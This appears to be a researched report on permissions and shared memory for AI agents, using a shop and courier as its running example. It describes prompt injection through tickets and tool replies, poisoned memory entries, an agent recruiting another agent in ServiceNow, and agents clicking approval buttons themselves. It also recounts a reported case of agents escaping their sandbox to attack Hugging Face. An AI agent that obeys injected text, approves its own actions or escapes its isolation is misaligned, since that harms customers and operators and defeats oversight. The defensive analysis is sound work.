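| 10:00 | The support agent reads the record | The issuer grants only the fields that a replacement requires, without past refunds |
| 10:01 | It writes the summary | The notes refuse text drawn from the record, because some of their readers may not see the record |
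| 10:02 | The permission expires | Expiry stops further reading, but only discarding the agent's context would prevent a later summary |
| 11:00 | The courier's agent reads the summary | The notes check whether the reader has a right to the sources behind the entry |

Just-in-time access ordinarily includes only the 10:00 check. The checks at 10:01 and 11:00 depend on where the text came from, which an access token doesn't record.

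Discarding the context would have helped if the agent had written its summary at 10:05. Its permission would have ended three minutes earlier, but it could still have written the same text from its context. Starting each ticket with an empty context prevents this, though the agent must then ask for the record again whenever the customer replies. An empty context has no effect on a summary already in the notes.

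### What just-in-time access still achieves

Just-in-time access still limits what the support agent can read, and therefore how much it can copy into the notes. It also means that fewer agents read each record, and the issuer's log shows the purpose each one gave. With role-based access, an ordinary access log would show who read the record but not why.

These gains shrink as the notes accumulate. If the support agent writes 20 summaries a day, the notes will contain 600 after a month. A two-minute permission to read the notes would then let the courier's agent read all 600 summaries, even though the issuer approved access to each record separately. The shop should therefore issue permissions for the notes one complaint at a time. The courier's agent would still learn about the three refunds, but only for this customer.

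The stated purpose also gets lost. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, discusses "contextual integrity", the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the context in which someone recorded it. The issuer's log shows that the support agent read the record to replace a lamp. The summary doesn't include that purpose, so nothing stops another agent from using the summary to judge the customer's honesty.

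### Labels that travel with the information

One remedy is to attach the restriction to the information. Dorothy Denning published a lattice model of secure information flow in 1976, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Every document, tool result and memory entry gets a label, and an ordinary program outside the language model checks the labels before information moves.

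A lattice is a set of labels in which some are stricter than others, and any two have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. That label is the right one for text that combines two sources. The simplest labels for the shop are lists of permitted readers. If *R*(*x*) is the set of agents that may read *x*, then a summary of a customer's record and a message from the courier gets:

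*R*(summary) = *R*(record) ∩ *R*(message)

Suppose the support and accounts agents may read the record, and the support and courier's agents may read the message. Only the support agent may then read the summary. An agent may write text to a store only if everyone who can read the store may also read the text:

*R*(store) ⊆ *R*(text)

The courier's agent can read the notes but not the record, so this rule would have blocked the summary at 10:01.

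Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to ordinary code, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its output came from which input. The safe assumption is that everything in its context influenced everything it writes. But then, once the support agent has read the record, all its later output gets the record's label. The agent could not tell the courier anything, not even that the lamp arrived broken, which the customer wrote in her complaint.

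Bhattarai and Vu recognise this problem, which they call over-tainting. They propose "declassification", an explicit operation that relaxes a label and adds an entry to the audit log. For the shop, this could be a short program that copies the order number, the delivery address and a date into a form for the courier. The agent shouldn't be able to declassify free text on its own, because a hijacked agent could then declassify the refund history too.

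Bhattarai and Vu set targets for such a system, including no leaks between users on a labelled-memory test and fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked. They report no measurements, so it is unknown how often declassification would be needed in practice. They don't claim that labels can perfectly clean free text.

### Who may read an entry

Most agent software doesn't control access this finely. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent its own store that no other agent can read. Sharing everything leaks private information, while separate stores prevent agents from learning from each other. The survey suggests a compromise in which a project manager's agent sees summaries of a developer agent's work but not the code changes, and describes access lists for this kind of memory as "unexplored".

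*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar system, so that claim is a little too strong. The system represents permissions as graphs that link users to agents and agents to resources, and the links can change over time. Each user has a private memory, separate from the shared memory. Every entry permanently records which agents contributed to it, which resources they used and when. When an agent requests an entry, the system checks this record against current permissions. It can also give the agent a filtered or rewritten version, so the courier's agent might see the delivery date without the refund history.

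Combining this check with just-in-time access creates a problem. At 11:00, nobody has permission to read the customer's record, because the only permission expired at 10:02. If reading the notes requires a current permission for every source, even the support agent can't read its own summary. The notes need a longer-lasting rule about who is eligible to see such information, such as "support and accounts", which is effectively a role. Cornejo's rule prescribes just-in-time access for agents that share, but the check that would protect this customer at 11:00 depends on a standing rule.

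*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the intersection of reader lists described above. The system records the sources that an agent could see when it wrote an entry, and limits the entry to readers allowed to see all of those sources. If there are none, only the agent that wrote the entry can read it. If the system has no access list for any source, however, every agent working on the task can read the entry, which is the wrong default for customers' data.

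Searches of agent memory usually rank entries by how closely they match the question. MAP-Graph first removes the entries that the agent is not allowed to read, then ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score. Wang and colleagues explain that if the system only lowered the rank of forbidden entries, one that matched the question closely enough could still rank first.

Where the filter runs also matters. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that enforces access in the search index, so a search can't return another user's private entries. Some products don't do this for every operation. Neo4j, a database company, warns in its documentation for *Cross-agent memory sharing* that storing a user identifier with an entry doesn't mean every read will check it. It also advises against having the application filter the results after the search. If the search returns the ten best matches and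 the application removes nine, the user gets one result even if the database contains many others she is allowed to see.

The shop could also share less. The system in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) lets colleagues share settings, task specifications and finished work, but never conversations, reasoning or logs of tool calls. The shop's equivalent would be a form with fields only for an order number, a problem type and an agreed solution. The support agent would have nowhere to mention past refunds, but it also couldn't record unusual, useful details such as the customer's broken doorbell.

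### Testing the filters

A filter can fail even when its rules are correct. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, an operational memory service for companies that run many agents. The test used four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its whole group and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of these 192 searches, 164 should have returned nothing.

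The search returned a forbidden secret in 72 of those 164 cases, or 43.9%. It also failed to return a permitted secret in 4 of the other 28. The agents searched with a key that covered the whole company, and only a filter in each search was meant to separate the groups. In another test of the same service, agents searched 80 times for facts that belonged to other groups and found none. The two results are hard to reconcile, so 43.9% isn't a reliable leak rate even for this one service.

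Margalit and colleagues found a clearer fault in how agents fetched an entry directly by its identifier. They gave an agent its own key, which did not entitle it to read other groups' entries, and it fetched one anyway. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that returned the entry checked only which company the entry belonged to. An agent could therefore have passed a whole entry to another group by copying its identifier into a message. The operator fixed the fault the next day, and the service then refused all 36 such attempts.

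The team that built MemClaw also built the test, which covered only one company's account. But a team has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. The fault also affects just-in-time access, because even a perfectly scoped permission gives no protection if one of the ways into the store doesn't check it.

An attacker may not need to exploit a fault. Margalit and colleagues cite MEXTRA, an attack that recovers private conversations from an agent's memory using only carefully worded questions. The agent has permission to read the memory store and repeats its contents in its answers, as a confused deputy would, so the attacker never opens the store directly.

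Wang and colleagues compared MAP-Graph with seven other arrangements on 2,700 invented tasks. In each task, four agents take turns and the last one proposes an action, such as sending a report. The system then decides whether to allow it. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table gives the main results for five of the arrangements. The last three columns each cover 450 tasks in which the right decision was to stop or change the action.

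| Arrangement | Unauthorised reads that succeeded | Private information leaked | Action allowed after permission was withdrawn | Action allowed despite a poisoned source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No attempts | 32.4% | 39.8% | 33.6% |
| One shared store | 100% | 20.9% | 47.6% | 30.9% |
| A separate store for each agent | No attempts | 18.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Adapted Collaborative Memory | 43.1% | 19.3% | 39.8% | 33.1% |
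| MAP-Graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row is Wang and colleagues' adaptation of Collaborative Memory for their benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the original works.

The values in the first column are hard to compare across rows. On a subset of 540 tasks, the shared store recorded 48 unauthorised reads out of 48 attempts, while the adapted Collaborative Memory recorded 990 out of 2,323. A store with a filter shouldn't produce 20 times as many unauthorised reads as one without, so the two probably count attempts differently.

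Agents with no memory still "leaked" in 32.4% of the private tasks, because the benchmark counts a leak whenever the system allows the action, even if no secret appears. Much of the leakage in the table therefore comes from a small model approving actions it should have refused, rather than from information passing through memory.

MAP-Graph's zeros also depend on the benchmark marking which sources are private, revoked or poisoned. A real shop wouldn't have those marks. A fairer comparison is with a version that gets the same marks but checks only those stored with each entry, without tracing the entry back through earlier summaries. That version allowed unsafe actions in 20.8% of all tasks, compared with 1.5% for MAP-Graph. This is reasonable evidence that tracing an entry's origins helps when those origins are marked correctly.

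Wang and colleagues also tested MAP-Graph with parts switched off. Without the filter on reading, its overall success rate rose from 95.0% to 96.0% and it still recorded no leaks in the final actions, but every attempted unauthorised read succeeded. The agents made better decisions because they had seen more, including information they were not authorised to see. A test of only the final actions would have made removing the filter look like an improvement.

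Protection also competes with usefulness in *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of 91 long conversations among several people who share one agent. Its 2,218 hidden checkpoints test whether the agent gives people the information they are entitled to, withholds the rest and forgets what they ask it to delete. These three goals consistently conflicted across the models and memory systems tested.

### Taking information back

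If the customer asks the shop to delete her record, the shop can do so and still have her refund history in the notes. Ding and colleagues list the places where a deleted fact can survive, including logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and skills that an agent has learned from past work.

Provenance, a record of where each entry came from, lets the system find these copies. When someone withdraws access to a source, MAP-Graph clears the source's list of readers and updates the entries that refer to it directly. It detects the effect on summaries linked to the source indirectly when an agent next tries to use them. It keeps the affected entries so people can investigate later, but restricts their use.

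Blocking further reads isn't enough to protect information that an agent has already shared. With its read filter on but its final check on actions off, MAP-Graph allowed the action in 35.1% of the tasks where someone had withdrawn a permission, although no unauthorised read succeeded. Some of these failures may come from information the agents already had. But agents without memory failed in 39.8% of the same tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment how many failures had this cause.

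Other memory systems often fail to carry a change or deletion through to the entries that depend on it. Ding and colleagues describe a benchmark for this, called MEME, on which the tested systems scored 3% on one type of task, Cascade, and 1% on another, Absence.

Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that hides every entry derived from a deleted source and republishes only those that pass a new check. The method needs a complete record of which sources each entry came from, and summaries often destroy that record. If the shop keeps a permanent log that contains the customer's data, it can't honour her request because nobody can alter the log. The log could store identifiers instead of the data, but then investigators couldn't see what an agent had read.

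None of this affects the courier company's own systems. If the company's agent copied the summary at 11:00, the shop can only ask the company to delete the copy.

### False entries in shared memory

Sharing is also risky because what one agent writes can influence what another does. Suppose a customer claims in her complaint that the manager has agreed to refund her without further checks. The support agent believes her and writes "manager has approved refunds without checks" in the notes. Three weeks later, the accounts agent, which can issue much larger refunds, reads the note and pays her £400. The customer never contacted the accounts agent, and both agents stayed within their permissions.

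The note remained for three weeks, even though the support agent's permission to write to the notes may have lasted only seconds. When an agent later acts on the note, just-in-time access helps only if the issuer takes its facts from the order database, because it can be misled by the notes just as it can by a poisoned ticket.

Summaries make this attack more convincing because a stranger's claim then appears under the name of the shop's own agent. Ding and colleagues describe a proposed defence in which whether an entry can influence actions depends on a verifiable record of its origin, which no later summary can change. The note would then still count as a customer's claim when the accounts agent read it.

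Secrecy labels don't provide this protection. Bhattarai and Vu give an example with three levels, "untrusted", "internal" and "confidential", in which information may move only towards the stricter levels. This keeps confidential records from strangers, but it also lets a stranger's untrusted text into the internal notes, which is how the false approval got there. The shop would need a second label for how far agents may rely on a text. Margalit and colleagues mention a system, Fides, with separate labels for confidentiality and integrity.

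Bhattarai and Vu have another rule that would help. If the latest input is untrusted, the agent can't read confidential material until a user confirms the step. At the shop, this would have the same drawback as Meta's Rule of Two, since an employee would have to confirm nearly every ticket.

MAP-Graph's rules are just as difficult to apply to a support desk. The system blocks a high-risk action if any entry the action relies on has an untrusted, private or revoked source. If the shop labelled complaints as untrusted, customer records as private and refunds as high-risk, MAP-Graph would block every refund based on a note about a complaint. The shop could label complaints as trusted, but MAP-Graph would then let the false approval through as well.

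Someone also has to decide which entries become shared. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access control can't make this decision alone, because an agent permitted to write an entry may still write one that shouldn't guide other agents. At present, software usually decides. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real agents' memories, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's explicit approval.

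Researchers have paid relatively little attention to what gives an entry the right to influence an action, which Ding and colleagues call its authority. Of the 435 works they classified on the state that agents keep over time, only 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties they tracked, while 269 covered retrieving information. The 363 works that didn't deal with authority may still address access control, because who may use an entry falls under a separate property called scope. The sample wasn't exhaustive, and the labels involved some judgement, with two coders agreeing at a rate of 0.74 on the six properties. But many of the searches specifically targeted authority, deletion and recovery, so the low figure probably isn't just the result of searches that missed relevant works.

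Correcting a false entry can also be difficult. When MemClaw accepted two conflicting entries in Margalit and colleagues' tests, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries before the service could compare them. Some were true duplicates, because the test reused similar wording. Others were probably contradictions that looked like duplicates, since a correction often repeats most of the original sentence. If an employee tries to replace "manager has approved refunds without checks" with "manager has not approved refunds without checks", the service might reject the correction and keep the false note.

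## What goes wrong when agents deal with other agents and outside services?

The shop can eventually correct a false entry in its own notes. But when its agent asks another company's agent to do something, part of the work happens under permissions, rules and logs that the shop doesn't control.

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp will be at work when the replacement arrives, and asks the shop to send it to her office. The support agent asks the courier's agent to redirect parcel 88. The courier's agent then calls a third company's address service to confirm that the office exists and find its delivery zone.

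| Step | Whose authority applies | Credential shown | What the receiver's log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to shop | The customer's, over her own order | Her login | She asked for a new delivery address |
| Support agent to courier's agent | The shop's, as the courier's client | A token the courier issued to the shop | The shop asked to redirect parcel 88 |
| Courier's agent to address service | The courier's, as a subscriber | The courier's access key | The courier looked up an address |

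The customer's request started the chain, but only the shop's log records that request. If the redirect turns out to be a theft, an investigator has to match three companies' logs by time. A shared reference number would help, but Chen, Chen and colleagues found no standard field for one in OAuth tokens (*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, 2026). Developers add their own fields, which another company's software may not recognize.

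The step between the two agents is the hardest to control. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the courier's agent must authenticate every request, but each company writes its own rules about what a client may do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that the request has no field naming the operation. The courier's agent has to infer from the message text that the shop wants a redirect. The courier therefore can't enforce a rule such as "retailers may redirect parcels but not cancel them" until its agent calls one of its own tools.

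### Roles in another organisation

The shop's "support" role has five permissions, while the courier's own support staff might be able to open any parcel record and waive charges. If the shop's support agent presented a token with the role "support", the courier couldn't tell which permissions the shop meant, and the shop could change them the next day.

The courier would probably define its own role, such as "retail partner", and assign it to the shop. According to AGNTCY, somebody usually has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and keep the registration up to date. A shop with five agents and 20 partners would have 100 registrations. The shop's agents could share one registration per partner, but then its marketing agent could redirect parcels too.

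Tomašev and colleagues would base standing permissions for routine work on attributes that outsiders can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a reputation score. This avoids the need for shared role names. But a certificate doesn't show whether the agent has a reason to deal with parcel 88. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

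Roles also cause trouble when an agent gives part of its work to a helper agent. If the courier's agent starts a helper to check the office address, it might lend the helper the credential that can redirect every parcel. The helper only needs to look up one address, but an injected instruction in the address service's reply could make it redirect parcels.

Chen and colleagues give the example of four agents handling an insurance claim. One reads the customer's policy, one verifies the incident, one approves or denies the claim, and one pays the approved amount. The verifying agent shouldn't be able to pay, and the paying agent shouldn't see the policy. A single "claims" role would let all four agents see the policy and make payments.

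The courier's agent can also become a confused deputy, because it works for many retailers with a credential that covers all their parcels. A fraudster who opens a retail account could ask it to redirect parcel 88. If the agent agrees, the parcel system receives a valid credential and changes the address. Agent2Agent requires checks on who may read or cancel a task, but those checks don't cover parcels. The courier has to compare the parcel's sender with the client making the request, preferably in the parcel system, where a persuasive message can't affect the check.

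### Narrowing authority at each step

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should never pass on its full authority when it delegates part of a task. It should pass on only the permissions that part requires. If *P*<sub>k</sub> is the set of permissions after *k* steps and *E*<sub>k</sub> is their expiry time, then:

*P*<sub>k+1</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>k</sub> and *E*<sub>k+1</sub> ≤ *E*<sub>k</sub>

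For example, the shop could authorise the courier's agent to redirect parcel 88 to the customer's office until 10:15. The courier's agent could let a helper make that change until 10:05, but it couldn't extend the helper's permission to parcel 89 or to 10:30.

The address lookup doesn't fit this rule. The shop can't pass on permission to use the address service because it has none, so the courier supplies that permission from its own subscription. The courier's agent therefore holds permissions from two sources, and each set has to narrow separately. A system that required every permission to come from the customer would block the lookup. But if agents may add their own permissions, somebody has to check that they don't use them for a caller who lacks the right.

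The receiving company also needs to verify that each step narrowed the authority. Chen and colleagues want the company to be able to check this from the credential itself, and to confirm that the agents still act for the same person. They write that OAuth has no standard way to represent a chain of several agents. This is slightly overstated, because the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets a token list a chain by nesting each earlier agent inside the entry for the next. But services must base their decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only, so the list doesn't prove that any step narrowed the authority.

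Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't necessarily limit what the agents can do together. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a user lets a travel assistant spend up to 100 units on a trip. The assistant delegates the flight to one agent and the hotel to another. If each may spend up to 100, neither has more authority than the assistant, but together they can spend 200. Giving each agent 50 prevents this, but it also blocks a trip with a 60-unit flight and a 35-unit hotel. The two agents would need to share a running total, and Chen and colleagues found no standard way to do that across companies.

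Tomašev and colleagues would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on. They suggest that an outside party sometimes approve the transfer, because an agent can be good at a task and still be a poor judge of which other agents to trust.

### Proving who delegated what

Even with narrow permissions, the courier has to take the shop's word that the customer asked for the redirect. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose giving the receiving service proof from the user. Their design uses three tokens:

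- An identity token describes the user. It comes from an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites.
- An agent token identifies the agent, and can also describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act for her. It should include an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.

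The customer's delegation token could let the support agent redirect parcel 88 to her office before noon. The courier would check her signature, both identity tokens and the limits. If the courier refused every redirect without such a token, a hijacked support agent couldn't send other customers' parcels to an accomplice. The token would help much less if its scope were just "manage my deliveries", or if someone had stolen the customer's login.

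The limits are hard to write. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on its own. Formal permission languages are precise but often specific to one system, so the courier may not understand how the shop defines either "redirect" or "support". South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate the user's wishes into formal rules for her to review, but they leave testing the translation to future work.

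The courier also has to trust the identity provider. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that a person or agent can present without relying on one central provider. They can reveal less about the user, but developers would have to do more work to support renewal and revocation.

### Just-in-time permissions without a common issuer

Inside the shop, one issuer can check the order database and sign a permission that every service trusts. But the courier has its own issuer and has no particular reason to trust the shop's.

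Chen and colleagues describe the hardest case, in which a manufacturer's purchasing agent contacts a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. The supplier has to establish which organisation is accountable for the agent, whether the agent really acts for the employee it names, whether it has authority to place this order, and whether anyone has revoked that authority. Existing methods usually assume that the companies have already exchanged keys. The shop and its regular courier can exchange keys when they sign a contract, but the support agent can't if it finds a new courier mid-task.

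If a poisoned ticket misleads the shop's issuer, the courier receives a correctly signed permission for a fraudulent redirect, so even a trusted signature doesn't prevent the fraud.

#### Tokens that travel too far

An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who copies it, and a chain of agents creates more places to copy it. Under the Agent2Agent specification, a credential that an agent needs during a task should normally reach it directly over a secure channel. Companies can agree to send credentials through the chain instead, but this exposes the credentials to every agent along the way. The specification therefore recommends making these credentials usable only by the agent that requested them and encrypting any sensitive contents.

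DPoP, an OAuth extension, can bind a token to an agent by tying it to a private key. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Chen and colleagues note that this is awkward for short-lived helpers, since each one needs its own key and token. DPoP also doesn't stop a hijacked agent that has legitimate use of the key. The IETF proposal *AAP* (July 2026) would keep secrets out of the text the model processes, so that an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. The agent could still ask the software that holds the secret to make a harmful request.

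#### Withdrawals that arrive late

If the customer changes her mind, the shop has to withdraw the redirect permission everywhere. The standard OAuth revocation request cancels one token at a time, so to cancel a whole task, the shop needs its own record of every token connected with that task. But the shop may not know which tokens the courier's agent gave to helpers.

Services that store earlier decisions can add further delay. Suppose the courier downloads the shop's list of withdrawn permissions every five minutes, and the helper checks the courier's copy every ten. If the shop withdraws the permission at 10:00, the helper might not find out until 10:15. With *n* such delays in a row, the longest that a permission can remain usable after withdrawal is:

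min(*L*, *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *L* is the time left before the permission expires, and each *d* is the longest delay at one step. If the token expires at 10:08, the helper has to stop then. A short expiry time is therefore especially useful when the shop can't reach every helper.

Tomašev and colleagues want "circuit breakers" that immediately cancel permissions along the whole chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. The more modest goal of AAP is for revocation to reach other organisations within a fixed time. Neither approach could undo actions already completed, such as the delivery of a parcel to the wrong address.

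#### Work that stops when an issuer fails

The courier could avoid stale permissions by checking each request with the shop's issuer, but then it couldn't redirect parcels while that issuer was offline. An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is offline for about nine hours a year. If a request needs three such issuers and they fail independently, all three are available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, so the request would fail during about 26 hours a year.

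Chen and colleagues therefore want the receiving company to decide without calling the sender, using revocation information no older than a set limit. The courier would have to choose that limit. Five minutes might be reasonable for redirecting a lamp, but a courier carrying prescription drugs may prefer to refuse the request if it can't get current revocation information.

### When an Agent2Agent task needs approval

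Agent2Agent 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task to ask for authority it lacks. Suppose the customer made her request through her own shopping assistant. The courier's agent finds that her office is in a more expensive zone, so it needs approval for a £6 surcharge. It moves its task into the "authorization required" state and normally has to include a message explaining what it needs.

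The support agent can refuse, ask for a correction, or get the approval from a person or another service. Since it is working for the shopping assistant, it can also pause its task and pass the request up to the assistant, which can then ask the customer. When the courier's agent receives the approval, it can continue without waiting for another message from the support agent.

If the customer approves, it isn't clear whether she has authorised £6 once, any surcharge on this parcel, or surcharges on all her parcels. The 1.0 specification doesn't define how much an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY quotes a newer working draft, which states that Agent2Agent "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the resulting decision or credential. The company running the agent, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol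 has to define them.

The draft sets two limits, which Ghumare also describes. An agent must not treat a pause as permission, and it must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task. These are sensible defaults, but if the courier applies them strictly, a second surcharge requires a second request to the customer. In Anthropic's experiment, people became less likely to refuse dangerous requests as they saw more prompts.

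The customer may also get the request after she has forgotten why it matters. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday, she gets a request for permission to book a park and change her calendar, which could easily look like fraud to her. She may want to know which park and what it costs, but the standard OAuth screen only lets her accept or refuse.

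AGNTCY recommends showing the approver both the original goal and the specific action, which would help with the £6 surcharge. It would help less if the courier's agent asked for "an override on routing table 4", because neither the customer nor the shop knows what that would do. Passing a request up the chain is useful only when the people at the top know more about the decision than those lower down, so the courier's own staff should decide this one.

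The approval also has to come from a person. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent able to use a web page can click "Approve" itself, and suggest confirmation by phone or fingerprint.

AGNTCY outlines a token that would specify most of what an approval covers: the person, the agents in the chain, the task, the permitted action, the resource and an expiry time. It also proposes that the calling agent state the intended operation in a separate field. The receiving agent could refuse work outside that operation, but could never use the field to grant the caller extra permissions. The project doesn't issue such tokens yet, and it has an interest in promoting this approach because it wants companies to adopt its identity tools. In May 2026, Agent2Agent's developers published an experimental extension for approvals during a task.

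In April 2026, the Linux Foundation reported that more than 150 organisations supported the A2A protocol (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*). If each defines approvals differently, a token issued by one may mean nothing to another.

### The state of the IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on several of these problems. Its Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless somebody renews or replaces them, and many never become standards. Three drafts from its OAuth working group would help with parts of the parcel example:

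| Draft | What it would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Let the courier read the shop's public keys and other details from a web address, without registering the shop first | Whether the courier should trust the shop |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Let the shop's issuer vouch for a request to the courier's issuer | How to start without existing trust between the companies |
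| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of a request between the courier's internal services | How to carry them safely to the address service, which is outside the company |

The first is already influencing other protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, whose July 2026 rules recommend it when a client and an issuer have no existing relationship.

Other drafts deal with agents directly. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) is designed for agents that discover services as they work and need permissions long after the user has given them a task. Hardt's June version of the draft expires on 17 December 2026. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026) covers delegation by users, access between companies and human approval, and that version expires on 3 December. AAP would add trust between issuers as well as its time limit on revocation. Chen and colleagues' own draft describes the gaps without proposing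 a solution.

These proposals overlap, and a company that adopts one now may have to replace it later. For the next year or so, the shop and its courier will probably have to agree in their contract on what a redirect permission means and how long it lasts.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, to export data from those businesses' Salesforce accounts (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give them access to more systems. Drift's owner, Salesloft, worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August.

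A narrower role would have helped a lot here, because a website chat agent shouldn't normally need to export a company's support cases in bulk. Shorter grants would have helped only if they also covered refresh tokens, because a thief with a valid refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, even if each one expires after ten minutes.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how one agent could recruit another in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage internal requests. A user with few permissions hid an instruction in a record. When an employee with more permissions had a harmless agent read the record, that agent recruited a second agent that could change data. The second agent acted with the employee's permissions, not those of the user who wrote the instruction.

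This was a demonstration by researchers, not a real attack. A shorter grant would have made little difference, because the second agent acted while the employee's request was still in progress. Limiting the first agent to reading that record would have blocked the change, provided the same limit applied to any agent it recruited. A narrower role for the second agent would also have reduced the damage.

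In the third case, OpenAI (2026) concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to AGNTCY's summary, the agents were trying to solve a security benchmark. They used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's live systems.

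AGNTCY blames the incident on tying authority to the agent rather than to the task. That is only part of the explanation, because an agent that exploits a software flaw bypasses the permission system, however narrow its permissions are. Narrower, shorter-lived credentials could have limited how far the agents got if they used any credentials they found. OpenAI needed stronger isolation between the agents and the internet to stop the initial escape.

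## How can roles and just-in-time permissions be combined?

Roles and just-in-time permissions fail in different ways, so each can limit the damage when the other fails. The support role keeps the shop's agent away from payroll even if a malicious ticket tricks the issuer, but it lets the agent refund any order at any time. A task grant can limit the agent to a single refund, but only if the issuer judges the task correctly. A common design therefore uses the role to cap the permissions the agent may ever hold, and task grants to set which of those it holds at a given time.

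### The role as a limit on the grant

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a way to combine roles and just-in-time permissions for agents that write a complete plan before they read any outside material. A separate component then carries out the plan and gets only the tool for its current step. While it calculates a total, for example, it can use a calculator but not email. The role sets a limit that applies across all steps, so an agent with a read-only role can't write data even if the plan mistakenly includes a step that does so.

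Some software has only the first of these limits. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, a developer can list tools for an agent and for each task. The task's list replaces the agent's list, and a task without a list gets all the agent's tools. The agent's list is therefore a default rather than an upper limit, so Del Rosario and colleagues want frameworks like CrewAI to add roles.

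If the agent works for a user, the user's own rights are a third limit. The permissions in force are then:

*P* = *U* ∩ *R* ∩ *G*

*U* is what the user may do, *R* is what the agent's role allows and *G* is what the issuer has granted for the task. For the broken lamp, *G* lets the agent read order 4417, refund up to £30 on it and email the customer. If the shop's manager asks for the refund, the agent can do all three. If the trainee asks, the agent can only read the order, because he isn't allowed to issue refunds or send email.

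Even if a malicious ticket completely fools the issuer, the agent can't go beyond *U* ∩ *R*. This limit protects payroll, but not the other orders that the support role can refund.

Most of the shop's requests come directly from customers, and no customer has the right to issue a refund. A strict intersection would therefore block every refund a customer requested. The shop could instead use the customer's identity to limit which orders the agent can act on, and grant the permission to pay under its own refund policy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, similarly separates an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone else's behalf. In its example, an agent can make a payment only if it has the invoice role, the user is an accounts analyst, the supplier is on an approved list, the amount is 5,000 or less and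 the risk score is below 70.

Each added layer can also block something a task needs, as happened with two tasks when Noyan added the role ceiling to the classifier.

The shop must also decide where to check each limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a trade-off. A check close to the model can take the task into account, but the agent may find a way around it. A check inside the payment system is much harder to avoid, but that system often receives only a credential. The issuer could work out *G* and put it in the token with both identities, so that the payment system can check all three limits itself.

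### Paying for extra access

The intersection treats each permission separately, and two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", which makes dangerous combinations expensive and forbids the worst ones. It has five parts:

- The baseline is a small set of permissions that the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the larger set from which the issuer may grant more. Only the agent's owner can change it.
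- The ceiling is a list of combinations that no session may have, whatever the agent can pay.
- A lease is the limited time for which the agent holds an extra permission.
- The budget pays for these permissions and refills over time. If it runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

The envelope does the job of the role ceiling in the layered design. Their "ceiling" is a separate ban on combinations.

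An extra permission has a weight of 1 unit a minute for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by this weight, so the agent can read for 60 minutes, write for 20 or administer for just under seven.

The price rises with the number of properties a session has from Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. If a session has *k* of the three, the issuer multiplies the cost by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*/3).

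| Dangerous properties in the session | Multiplier | Read, per minute | Write, per minute | Administer, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Three | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

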